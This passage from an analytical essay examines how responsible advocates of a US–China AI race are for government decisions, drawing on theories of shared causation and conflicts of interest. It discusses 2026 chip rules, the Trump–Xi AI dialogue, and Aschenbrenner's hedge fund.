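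The administration partly changed course in November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced limits on the use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish.

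The new rule does not seem to have come from the USCC either. The Commission had preferred renting chips to Chinese customers over selling them, but the government was now restricting some rentals while still licensing H200 sales. The Commission may have meant rentals through clouds under tighter American control, but officials were clearly not following its recommendations.

Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), so the loosening may have changed less in practice than on paper. It is still good evidence about who decides. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the president's new AI task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", and an outside advocate is only one voice among these.

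Race framing can also support either side of the dispute over chips. Sacks and Amodei both wanted the United States to win, but Sacks argued for keeping the world, including China, dependent on American technology, while Amodei argued for keeping the technology out of Chinese hands. An official who accepts that there is a race must still decide how to compete, which weakens the link between general race talk and any particular policy.

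### The dialogue with Beijing

A government convinced that it is in a race can still talk to its rival. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the two governments were discussing AI far beyond human ability.

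Trump did not abandon the race. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the country was at least a year ahead and did not want to share its technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results were close to the most that US–China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

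The talks went a little further in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked for joint work to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement.

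Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he explained, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. By the end of the month, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

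These are mostly announcements, and Bessent insisted that American laboratories still had to keep their lead. But in May the president refused to let a voluntary review slow American companies, and six months later he was offering China shared limits. Advocacy had not committed him to either course. Officials who can start talks with a rival during a supposed race can also reject a crash programme, so they are responsible if they choose one.

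Advocates can earn credit in the same way as blame. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, as Schmidt's commission had asked, and the understanding in Shenzhen extended the principle to other major operations. There is no proof that the commission's request led to either agreement. But anyone who blames the commissioners for the chip controls because their report came first should give them some credit for these agreements, which also followed the report.

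### Why responsibility does not add up to 100 per cent

Holding one person responsible for a decision need not make anyone else less responsible. Advocates who point to the officials' free choices often seem to assume otherwise, treating responsibility as a fixed amount to divide among everyone involved. On that view, if Trump bears 80 per cent of the responsibility for the postponed order, the people who called him can bear at most 20 per cent.

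How responsible people are depends on what they did, what they knew and how much control they had. Suppose a woman talks her brother into poisoning a neighbour's well. He knows what he is doing and could refuse. Neither is less to blame because the other was also involved.

Unlike blame, compensation is a fixed sum. If cleaning the well costs $10,000, a court can divide the bill between the brother and sister, since the neighbour should be paid only once. People may mistakenly divide blame the same way because they are used to dividing bills.

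What one person did can still change our judgement of another if it is evidence about the other's part. If the brother had already bought the poison when his sister spoke to him, she contributed less than we thought. If she had told him that it was harmless, he deserves less blame, or none. Similarly, evidence that Trump would have postponed the order without the telephone calls would reduce the callers' responsibility for the postponement, while evidence that they misled him would increase it and might reduce his. The fact that he was free to sign the order does not by itself change their responsibility or his.

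The rule also applies to officials. A member of Congress who voted for a crash programme could not shift the blame to the USCC by citing its report. The member would have to ask before voting what evidence the commissioners had that China was racing to AGI.

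## Blame for one essay when many said the same

When Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, American executives and officials had been talking about an AI race with China for more than six years. Others soon made similar arguments. In July Sam Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that a US-led coalition should keep authoritarian governments from controlling AI. Dario Amodei's entente strategy and the USCC's recommendation followed that autumn.

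Aschenbrenner could say that the race would have happened without his essay. He may be right, but every other advocate could say the same about their own contribution. If this defence cleared each of them, nobody would be responsible for something they had brought about together.

### Why the usual test clears everyone

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This test works well when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, but it fails in cases of overdetermination, where there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm.

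In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (2001) discusses a case that a Wisconsin court decided in 1927. Two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the destruction, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

*Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, is a closer parallel to race advocacy. Twenty-six mill owners released sewage into a creek, and the stench made a neighbour's land useless. Each owner's discharge was too small to do this alone, and the others would almost certainly have ruined the land without it. The court still held that all the owners had caused the injury. Similarly, one essay about China is rarely enough to change national policy, and the policy would usually have changed without it.

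### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Wright's solution, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), develops an idea of Hart and Honoré's. Under this test, an act contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that act.

Suppose nine advocates call for a crash programme, and any five of them would be enough to persuade Congress. Each advocate can be grouped with four others who would not have persuaded Congress without her but would have with her. Each of the nine therefore contributed to the decision. This reasoning follows Wright's analysis of causation, which most scholars think improves on Hart and Honoré's, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001) in *Causation and the Law*.

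The test doesn't count someone as a cause merely because they would have done the harm given the chance. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, the late fire didn't cause the destruction. Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, asks whether votes cast after a candidate already has enough to win are like the late fire. Nick argues that they normally aren't, because an election treats all the votes as if people had cast them at the same moment. Advocacy has no single day on which it all counts, so if five advocates had persuaded Congress by March, an essay published in April would have contributed nothing to its decision.

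Aschenbrenner can therefore argue that some of what he is blamed for had already happened, which is a better defence than saying it would have happened anyway. He published too late to cause the chip controls of October 2022 or the general belief that the United States was in an AI race with China. But this defence doesn't cover the narrower idea that the two countries were racing to superintelligence and that Washington should organise its policy around winning, because few people had urged that in public when he published in June 2024.

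The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test has no definition of "sufficient". For example, drinking poisoned tea is sufficient to kill a woman only if she isn't immune to the poison and nobody gives her an antidote, and it is hard to know where to end the list of such conditions.

The objection is more serious in politics than in the poison case, because nobody knows how many advocates it would take to persuade Congress, or whether Congress would also need a frightening Chinese breakthrough. The test also applies only to results that have happened. No crash programme exists, so an advocate can at most have made one more likely.

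### A number for degrees of responsibility

The NESS test determines only whether an act was a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that also reflects how close the act came to being decisive. They compare two elections with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, a supporter's vote would have been decisive only if five others had voted the other way.

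One measure of a person's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the person's act decisive. Someone who didn't cause the result scores 0. Each person who voted for the winner scores 1 in an election won 6–5 and 1/6 in one won 11–0.

If nine advocates speak and five are enough, four of the others would have to stay silent before any one advocate became decisive, so *k* is 4 and each of the nine scores 1/5. If exactly five speak, *k* is 0 and each scores 1. The table also includes a variant, suggested by Halpern, in which responsibility halves with each extra change.

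| Advocates who speak, when five suffice | *k* | 1/(*k* + 1) | 1/2^*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

These numbers aren't shares of a fixed total. Nine scores of 1/5 add up to 1.8, and five scores of 1 add up to 5.

An author usually decides whether to publish without knowing how many others will speak. Suppose she thinks five advocates in all and nine are equally likely. Her expected responsibility is half of 1 plus half of 1/5, or 0.6. Halving the score for each change would give about 0.53, so in this case the choice of formula matters less than her uncertainty.

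Chockler and Halpern call this expected value the degree of blame. They point out that a court may want to calculate it from what a person should have believed, which would suit a case like that of Holly Smith's doctor. If an author carelessly assumed that nine people were making her argument, but a short search would have found only five, her degree of blame would then be 1.

Halpern admits that the measure is naive, and it gives some odd results. In one of his examples, one voter has a single vote and another has 1,000, which can be split between the candidates. If both back the winner, the voter with one vote scores 1/2, because only the other voter would have to vote differently for that single vote to be decisive. A blogger who agreed with the president could score 1/2 in the same way. Halpern suggests giving some voices more weight, but whoever builds the model would then have to choose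 the weights.

A more basic problem is that an advocate can lower his score by recruiting others. If he is one of exactly five advocates, he scores 1. If he persuades four more people to join, his score falls to 1/5, although he has done more to promote the race.

Chockler and Halpern accept that their definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, which matter for moral blame. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. By their definition, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. If the prisoner is innocent and every marksman shoots willingly, few of us would think each deserves only a tenth of the blame of a lone killer. The number is useful for estimating how much an essay probably contributed, but not how much blame its author deserves.

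### Whether one more voice can be wrong

An advocate who contributed to a race could still ask why he should have kept quiet when his silence would have changed nothing. Derek Parfit's answer to a similar question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) was that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nick retells Parfit's example of a hundred people in a well that is filling with water. The weight of four people on a platform would work a lift and save them, but five people jump on. None of the five individually made a difference, yet it would be strange to deny them the credit that four would have earned. Blame should work the same way as credit, so Parfit's principle would count against an author whose essay belonged to a harmful set.

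A critic must then decide which texts belong in the set. A set of every statement that China competes in AI would include careful testimony as well as calls for a crash programme. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, also objected that Parfit assumed it was easy to get from the effects of a set of acts to who is responsible for each act. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit wrote of his old view that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He now held that blame depends on what each person had reason to believe when acting.

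Shelly Kagan also looks at the individual's position before the act. In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) he imagines a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether his purchase will trigger an order should expect, on average, to add one chicken to the orders. An advocate who thinks it equally likely that four or eight others will speak has a one-half chance of being decisive. Kagan would count half the expected harm against her, slightly less than the 0.6 that Chockler and Halpern's measure gives.

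"My essay probably changed nothing" is a weak defence when the stakes are high, because even a small chance of causing great harm matters. Suppose an essay had a one in 1,000 chance of tipping two countries into a race, and the race added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The expected death toll from publishing would be 80,000. These figures are invented, and the same arithmetic would support publishing if the advocate were right that a race would prevent something worse.

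Kagan's approach has trouble when everyone knows that the harm will happen regardless. If each of the nine advocates is certain that the other eight will speak, each can expect to change nothing, and we again end up blaming none of them. Some collective harms may also have no trigger. Thousands of remarks could shift public opinion without any one of them making a detectable difference, and there may then be no single remark that had a chance of being decisive.

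Julia Nefsky writes in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. She describes a Hillary Clinton supporter who knows her vote almost certainly won't be decisive but still thinks of it as real progress towards a Clinton victory. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Nefsky says an act can help only if, when the person acts, the result could still fail to occur partly because too few people act that way. A vote cast before the result is settled helps, but a pint of water poured into a full tank does not.

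This fits *Situational Awareness* well. In 2024 the idea of a government race to superintelligence may have been at risk of failing for lack of advocates, although the general idea of an AI race was not. James Fanciullo replies in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason we have to act in such cases can't be the one she identifies. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's essay could have helped a race along without that being a reason for him not to publish it. A critic would then have to argue from the chance that the essay made a difference.

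In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the project that causes it, even if their own part made no difference. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when many crews dropped their bombs on a city that was already burning. Each airman had joined the raid to help destroy the city, so he couldn't excuse himself by saying that it would have burned without him.

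Kutz's theory suits people who work together, but the advocates of 2024 mostly didn't. Aschenbrenner and the USCC wanted similar things, but no one has shown that they planned anything together. The 26 mill owners had no common plan either, and they still ruined the land. An account that depends on shared intentions therefore leaves out many people who contribute to a harm separately. It may also be too hard on an airman whose bombs fell into the sea, since by its standard he took part as fully as the rest.

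For independent authors, Kagan's question about the chance of making a difference seems the most useful, provided we estimate that chance as of the time of writing and not with hindsight. Nefsky's condition helps with the estimate, because another essay is more likely to help an argument that still needs supporters. On Parfit's later view, the estimate should also rest on what the author had reason to believe.

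### How far "Situational Awareness" reached

The essay found readers outside AI safety circles. According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner was already known within those circles, but to most people he "appeared seemingly overnight" when he published the 165-page essay. Fortune (2026) called it a "viral manifesto". In September 2024, Ivanka Trump recommended it on X as an excellent and important read. She held no public office, but she had been an adviser in her father's first administration, and he won his second term less than two months later.

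Her endorsement shows that the essay had reached the president's family, but not that the president read it or changed his mind about anything. There is less evidence about officials. When Vice President Vance talked about his reading in May 2025, he discussed "AI 2027". No senior official appears to have publicly credited *Situational Awareness* with a particular decision.

Some critics on online forums credit the essay with more influence, as *Against Aschenbrenner* does. Their case would be stronger if they named someone in Washington whom the essay had persuaded.

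The government's later actions are some evidence that Aschenbrenner persuaded few policymakers. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in 2026 and found that commercial deals and looser export controls had departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach judged the essay's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner could still have influenced how officials talk.

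There is much stronger evidence that others had established the race framing before him. Schmidt was using it in 2017, and his commission used it in 2021. GovAI described it to every participant in its 2018 survey as the view of leading analysts.

The texts that followed *Situational Awareness* are weaker evidence that someone would have made its argument anyway, because it may have influenced them. Amodei took the name of his entente strategy from a forthcoming RAND paper, which suggests that his version had at least partly separate origins. Nobody has shown whether the USCC's version did too.

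### Causing a race, hastening it and changing it

Even if the race would have happened without *Situational Awareness*, the essay could still have changed when it happened, how dangerous it became or who supported it. Each of these effects would need its own evidence.

The weakest charge against Aschenbrenner is that he caused the race. The commercial and military competition came before him, and it isn't clear that the two governments have begun racing to superintelligence. If they do, his essay may count as a cause under the NESS test, but so will many other contributions.

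He might instead have made a race start sooner. A nurse who poisons a dying man a week before his illness would have killed him can't plead that he would have died anyway, because she took a week of his life. If a race to superintelligence was bound to begin in 2030 and an essay made it begin in 2029, the author is causally responsible for the lost year. That year could matter a good deal if safety researchers would have used it well. But nobody has shown that *Situational Awareness* moved any government decision by even a month, and a claim about timing is hard to test without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

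The essay might also have made the race more extreme. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, greater enmity between the teams makes the leader less careful. With a lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the safety level from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 50 per cent. Any increase in enmity within this range raises the risk, so a new warning that the free world's survival is at stake can do harm even after many others have said similar things. Nick notices a similar effect in elections. Surplus votes don't change who wins, but a politician who wins by a landslide can claim a stronger mandate and may act more boldly.

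Aschenbrenner is more open to this charge than most earlier advocates because he wrote about a decisive advantage over every rival, while Schmidt's commission had talked about military readiness and research money. He also warned at length that people might lose control of superintelligence, which might have made some readers more cautious. No one has measured whether his essay did more to encourage a race or to encourage caution.

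The best argument that he had a distinctive effect is that he made racing to superintelligence respectable to people who had previously dismissed it. Many people in politics thought superintelligence was science fiction, but a former OpenAI researcher with charts of computing power was harder to dismiss. He also belonged to the group of people worried about AI safety, many of whom thought racing was reckless, and he argued that a lead would allow time for caution. Few other advocates had credibility with both groups.

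Whether a voice is redundant depends on the audience, because an argument that many people make to one group may reach another group through only one person. For that second group, *k* could be close to 0, even if it would be very high for Washington as a whole. His background and Ivanka Trump's post make it reasonable to infer that the essay reached such readers, but it would take interviews or surveys to show how many he converted.

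### Why a small effect can leave the blame whole

Suppose a journalist prints a false report that a bank is insolvent, without calling the bank to check. Eight other newspapers print the same story that morning, and the bank fails. It would probably have failed without his report. But he was just as careless as if he had been the only one to print it, because he skipped the same call, could foresee the same panic and was equally free to wait.

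Whether he is to blame for the act depends on whether it was wrong, whether he had control over it and what he ought to have known. The other newspapers change none of these, only how much of the bank's failure we can trace to him. He would still have been careless if the bank had survived, or if his newspaper had sold only ten copies. So an advocate can be fully to blame for a reckless text even if its marginal effect is close to zero.

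Other people's actions can still matter if the author knows about them. A journalist who knew eight newspapers had already printed the story would knowingly add less risk than one who thought he had a scoop. He might also take the other reports as evidence that the story was true. That would be a fair excuse if their reporters had investigated separately, but a poor one if they had all copied the same rumour.

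Aschenbrenner would have trouble relying on this excuse. He opened his series by estimating that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming, so by his own account he was telling everyone else something new. An author who believes that should expect a score closer to 1 than to 1/5 if his readers act on what he writes, and has to choose his words accordingly.

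A person can be fully responsible for something and still deserve only mild blame. Aschenbrenner deserves less blame because he was open about the risks, but the fact that many others argued for the same thing doesn't reduce his blame further. Similarly, he deserves no less credit for urging laboratories to protect their models from theft because others had recommended it before him.

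## Advocates with money at stake

After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner ran a hedge fund of the same name that invested in the power companies and data centres an AI race would need. Eric Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission that asked Congress to spend more on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, writes that many prominent promoters of the race "stand to benefit from it directly", through investments, looser rules and influence.

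A financial stake could make an advocate's claims less reliable without making the advocate more blameworthy, although critics sometimes treat the stake as if it settled the argument. Disclosing the stake might fix only one of these problems, the unreliability or the blame.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The philosopher Michael Davis gave the standard definition in "Conflict of Interest" (1982). A person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on him to exercise judgement on their behalf and he has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. Davis compared the interest to dirt in a sensitive gauge, which may still give the right reading but is less reliable than before.

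In "Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest" (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished a doctor's primary interest, such as the patient's health, from a secondary one, such as income. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, and conflict-of-interest rules exist only to stop it from dominating. Since outsiders can't reliably tell what motivates a particular doctor, the rules have to cover honest doctors too. Critics can therefore say that an adviser has a conflict of interest without accusing him of dishonesty.

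Schmidt and Jacob Helberg fit Davis's definition best, because they sat on commissions that Congress created to advise it. A company that lobbies for itself doesn't fit at all, since nobody relies on it to be impartial. Aschenbrenner is in between. He held no office, but he invited readers to rely on his judgement by telling them he was one of a few hundred people who could see what was coming.

### What a stake does to a claim, and to blame

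An advocate's financial stake matters more when the audience has to take more of what he says on trust. Readers can check Aschenbrenner's charts of computing power, and the charts' accuracy doesn't depend on what shares he owns, but most readers had to take Helberg's word that China was racing towards AGI.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing. An adviser with no stake would warn of a race 80 per cent of the time if there were one and 20 per cent of the time if there weren't. This adviser's warning should raise the senator's estimate to 63 per cent. An adviser who would profit from the warning might give it 95 per cent of the time if there were a race and 60 per cent of the time if there weren't. His warning is still evidence, but it should raise the estimate only to 40 per cent.

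If the same adviser said that China was *not* racing, the senator's estimate should fall to 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the neutral adviser said so. People who speak against their own interest deserve extra attention, which is why American courts admit some hearsay.

People with money at stake can also be sincere. David Edelman said at the Brookings discussion that there were people on both sides who "absolutely see this as a race". Someone may join a defence company because he fears China. His salary then gives him a reason to overlook evidence that the fear is exaggerated, and even he may not know how much of his confidence comes from the salary.

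An unpaid advocate who makes a careless claim is just as careless as one who profits from it, so a financial stake does not by itself make an advocate more to blame. But an advocate with a stake is more to blame if he hides it, or if he says things he doesn't believe to make money. He also has less excuse for an honest mistake, because someone who knows he would profit from one answer has a special reason to check it.

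### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner seems to have set up the fund's legal entity while he was finishing the essay, announced the fund and the essay together, and raised the money afterwards. Sources give different founding dates, but these are compatible with that sequence. *Situational Awareness LP* (kiankyars, 2026), a reconstruction from regulatory filings, dates the legal entity to 6 May 2024, about a month before the essay. The Situational Awareness website gives September 2024 as the founding date, and the fund made its first sale to investors on 1 November.

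He was open about the firm. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he discussed the opportunity in a podcast tied to the launch, saying that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow "you could maybe make 100x". His site named his main backers, including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

The fund grew quickly and then nearly failed. In March 2026 it reported $9.28 billion in regulatory assets, a measure that does not subtract borrowing. It later peaked at $45 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the fund had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own. When AI stocks fell in July, banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold most of his public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel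 at a discount of more than 10 per cent. About $10 billion remained.

In the latest figures for the whole fund, Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness reportedly lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to the end of September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. By then it was buying AI stocks again, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026), and several of them fell sharply in October. Aschenbrenner did not moderate his forecasts. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also backed Anthropic in the letter and expected Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors.

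An American crash programme would probably have raised the value of his power and data centre companies, and an agreement to slow down would probably have lowered it. But he did not always stand to gain from alarm about China. In January 2025 AI stocks fell because investors feared that DeepSeek's cheap model had changed the market. His fund thought they were overreacting and bought, so that week he stood to gain if investors worried less about a Chinese company. Goldman reports that after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine," a large technology fund held on to its shares.

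He also has close ties to the American laboratory Anthropic. The company was the fund's largest private holding before it listed on the stock market, and in July 2026 he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Aschenbrenner declined to comment on Goldman's article. His friend Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was in effect saying "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is." A spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in the fund. This is a good answer to the charge that he doesn't believe his own forecasts, but not to the charge of bias, because the more he has invested, the more it costs him to change his mind. The investment also supports only part of what he wrote, since someone could buy shares in data centres because they expect spending on AI to grow and still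 think a race with China would be a disaster.

One former colleague told Goldman that many people found Aschenbrenner's case convincing but disliked his stirring up rivalry with China and "raising money based off AGI hype". Another thought that he either no longer took the existential risk seriously or was "arguably being disingenuous". But he could take the risk seriously and still believe that an American lead is the safest option available. By his own account, he warned OpenAI about foreign theft of its models before it fired him in April 2024, so at least this part of his concern about foreign rivals seems to predate the fund. Some former colleagues, however, suspect that he was already preparing for the fund while he worked at OpenAI.

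### Schmidt, Helberg and the defence contractors

Eric Schmidt's commission finished its work in October 2021. A year later, CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, without disclosing them publicly. In May 2021, two months after the commission's final report, he took part in Anthropic's first large funding round. He also held billions of dollars in Alphabet shares.

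A spokeswoman told CNBC that Schmidt had complied with all the rules. He may have, because the rules allowed members of such commissions to file their financial disclosures confidentially. But members of Congress and the public who read the report could not take his new investments into account. According to Transformer, the commission had recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Other members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, whose financial interests readers could infer from their job titles.

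Helberg was an adviser to Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, while he sat on the USCC. Reuters mentioned the job in its story about his claim on China, so readers could discount the claim. Palantir would gain from any rise in government use of AI, though the USCC's AGI recommendation was aimed more directly at companies that build models and data centres. Helberg was also only one of the 12 commissioners who voted for it. His book *The Wires of War* (2021), published before he took the Palantir job, urged the United States to confront China over technology, and Palantir probably hired him partly for his views. His general hawkishness therefore doesn't need to be explained by Palantir's money, but his statement about AGI still lacks evidence.

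Palantir and Scale AI sold to the Pentagon while their chief executives warned about China. Palantir's Alex Karp said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", and Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

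The Army's ten-year agreement with Palantir, signed in August 2025, set a ceiling of $10 billion. Much of that was not new business, because the agreement folded in 75 existing contracts. Wang has traced his interest in national security to his childhood in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the laboratory that had built the atomic bomb. He may well have wanted to sell to the Pentagon because he feared China, but customers and legislators still had reason to check his spending figures with someone who wasn't selling anything.

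### Companies and paid messengers

OpenAI used the race to argue for nearly everything it wanted from the 2025 Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that every policy proposal mentioned it, including those to build data centres faster and use more AI in government. On copyright, OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

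OpenAI's warning has some merit, since a model trained on less data may be worse. But the company could also pay for the data, so the dispute was largely about whether writers and publishers would receive some of the money. OpenAI presented its own saving as a matter of national survival. It did so under its own name, however, and officials knew the request came from an interested party. The Action Plan did not include the copyright proposal.

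Advocacy is harder to judge when the audience can't see who is paying for it. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its affiliated advocacy group, Build American AI, has pressed Congress for a single national AI policy in place of state laws. WIRED reported in May 2026 that the group was offering influencers $5,000 a video.

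A person who reads out a warning for a fee would read it whether or not it was true, so in the senator's calculation it should leave the estimate at 30 per cent. Viewers who don't know about the fee will take the warning as the sincere opinion of someone they like, and if several influencers are paid to give it, they will take it as several independent opinions. American consumer rules require influencers to disclose payment when they endorse a product, but are much less clear about endorsing a policy. An influencer who doesn't disclose the fee is misleading the audience even if every fact in the video is correct.

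### "When the Chips Are Down"

The fullest study of these interests is "When the Chips Are Down" (2026) by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu summarised it in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The paper traces how technology companies have used the race with China since 2017 in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It finds that companies used the same story to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

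Liu describes two influential networks. The one under Biden included Schmidt, Anthropic, CSET and RAND, and wanted to slow China by denying it chips. CSET and RAND had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Under Trump, influence passed to a network around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, which preferred deregulation and exports. Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan's introduction, had been a managing director at Scale.

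Companies also used the story to argue against particular laws. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies and national security officials making similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules.

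This history shows that companies found the race useful and often asked for things that would make them money, but not what officials would have done if companies hadn't invoked China. Evidence on that question would come from cases in which companies invoked China and lost, and cases in which officials acted against China when no company had asked them to. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that state actors and policy pundits had largely driven the framing. If that is right, companies adopted a framing that officials already believed, which makes them less responsible for its origin but still responsible for how they used it.

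### One race, opposite interests

Nvidia and Anthropic agree that the United States is competing with China, but Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump to lift the ban on selling the H20 chip to China by arguing that America was better off if China depended on American designs.

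Each company's position on chips suits its financial interests. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese laboratories that want more of them. A company's interests therefore predict quite well which policy it will say the race requires. But the belief in a race can't be explained as a single industry's invention, because the interests within the industry conflict. Knowing those interests also doesn't show a legislator which company is right about chips.

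Anthropic has also acted against its interests. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which an executive estimated would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but Amodei kept attacking chip sales to China. These acts are reasonable evidence of sincerity, but they don't rule out bias, since the controls Amodei wants would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

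Critics of the race have funders too. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which also supports the centre where she is a resident journalist. A foundation worried about catastrophic risk might welcome an article that makes racing look foolish. But the article also names that foundation among the groups that shaped Biden's policy of containment, which was probably uncomfortable to publish. The grant is a reason to check Liu's claims, just as an investment in data centres is a reason to check Aschenbrenner's. Most of her claims can be checked against public documents.

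### What disclosure can and can't fix

Davis thought that an adviser who conceals a conflict of interest deceives the people who rely on him. Disclosing the conflict ends the deception but leaves his judgement as unreliable as before. Aschenbrenner's disclosure therefore reduces his blame, and disclosure would have reduced any blame Schmidt deserves, but it would not make either man's advice better.

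Disclosing a financial interest may even make advice worse. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who hadn't been told. Apparently some advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or expected the guessers to mark their figures down. Valuing coins is very different from advising Congress, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a financial interest in a biography solves the problem.

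### Reversing the stake

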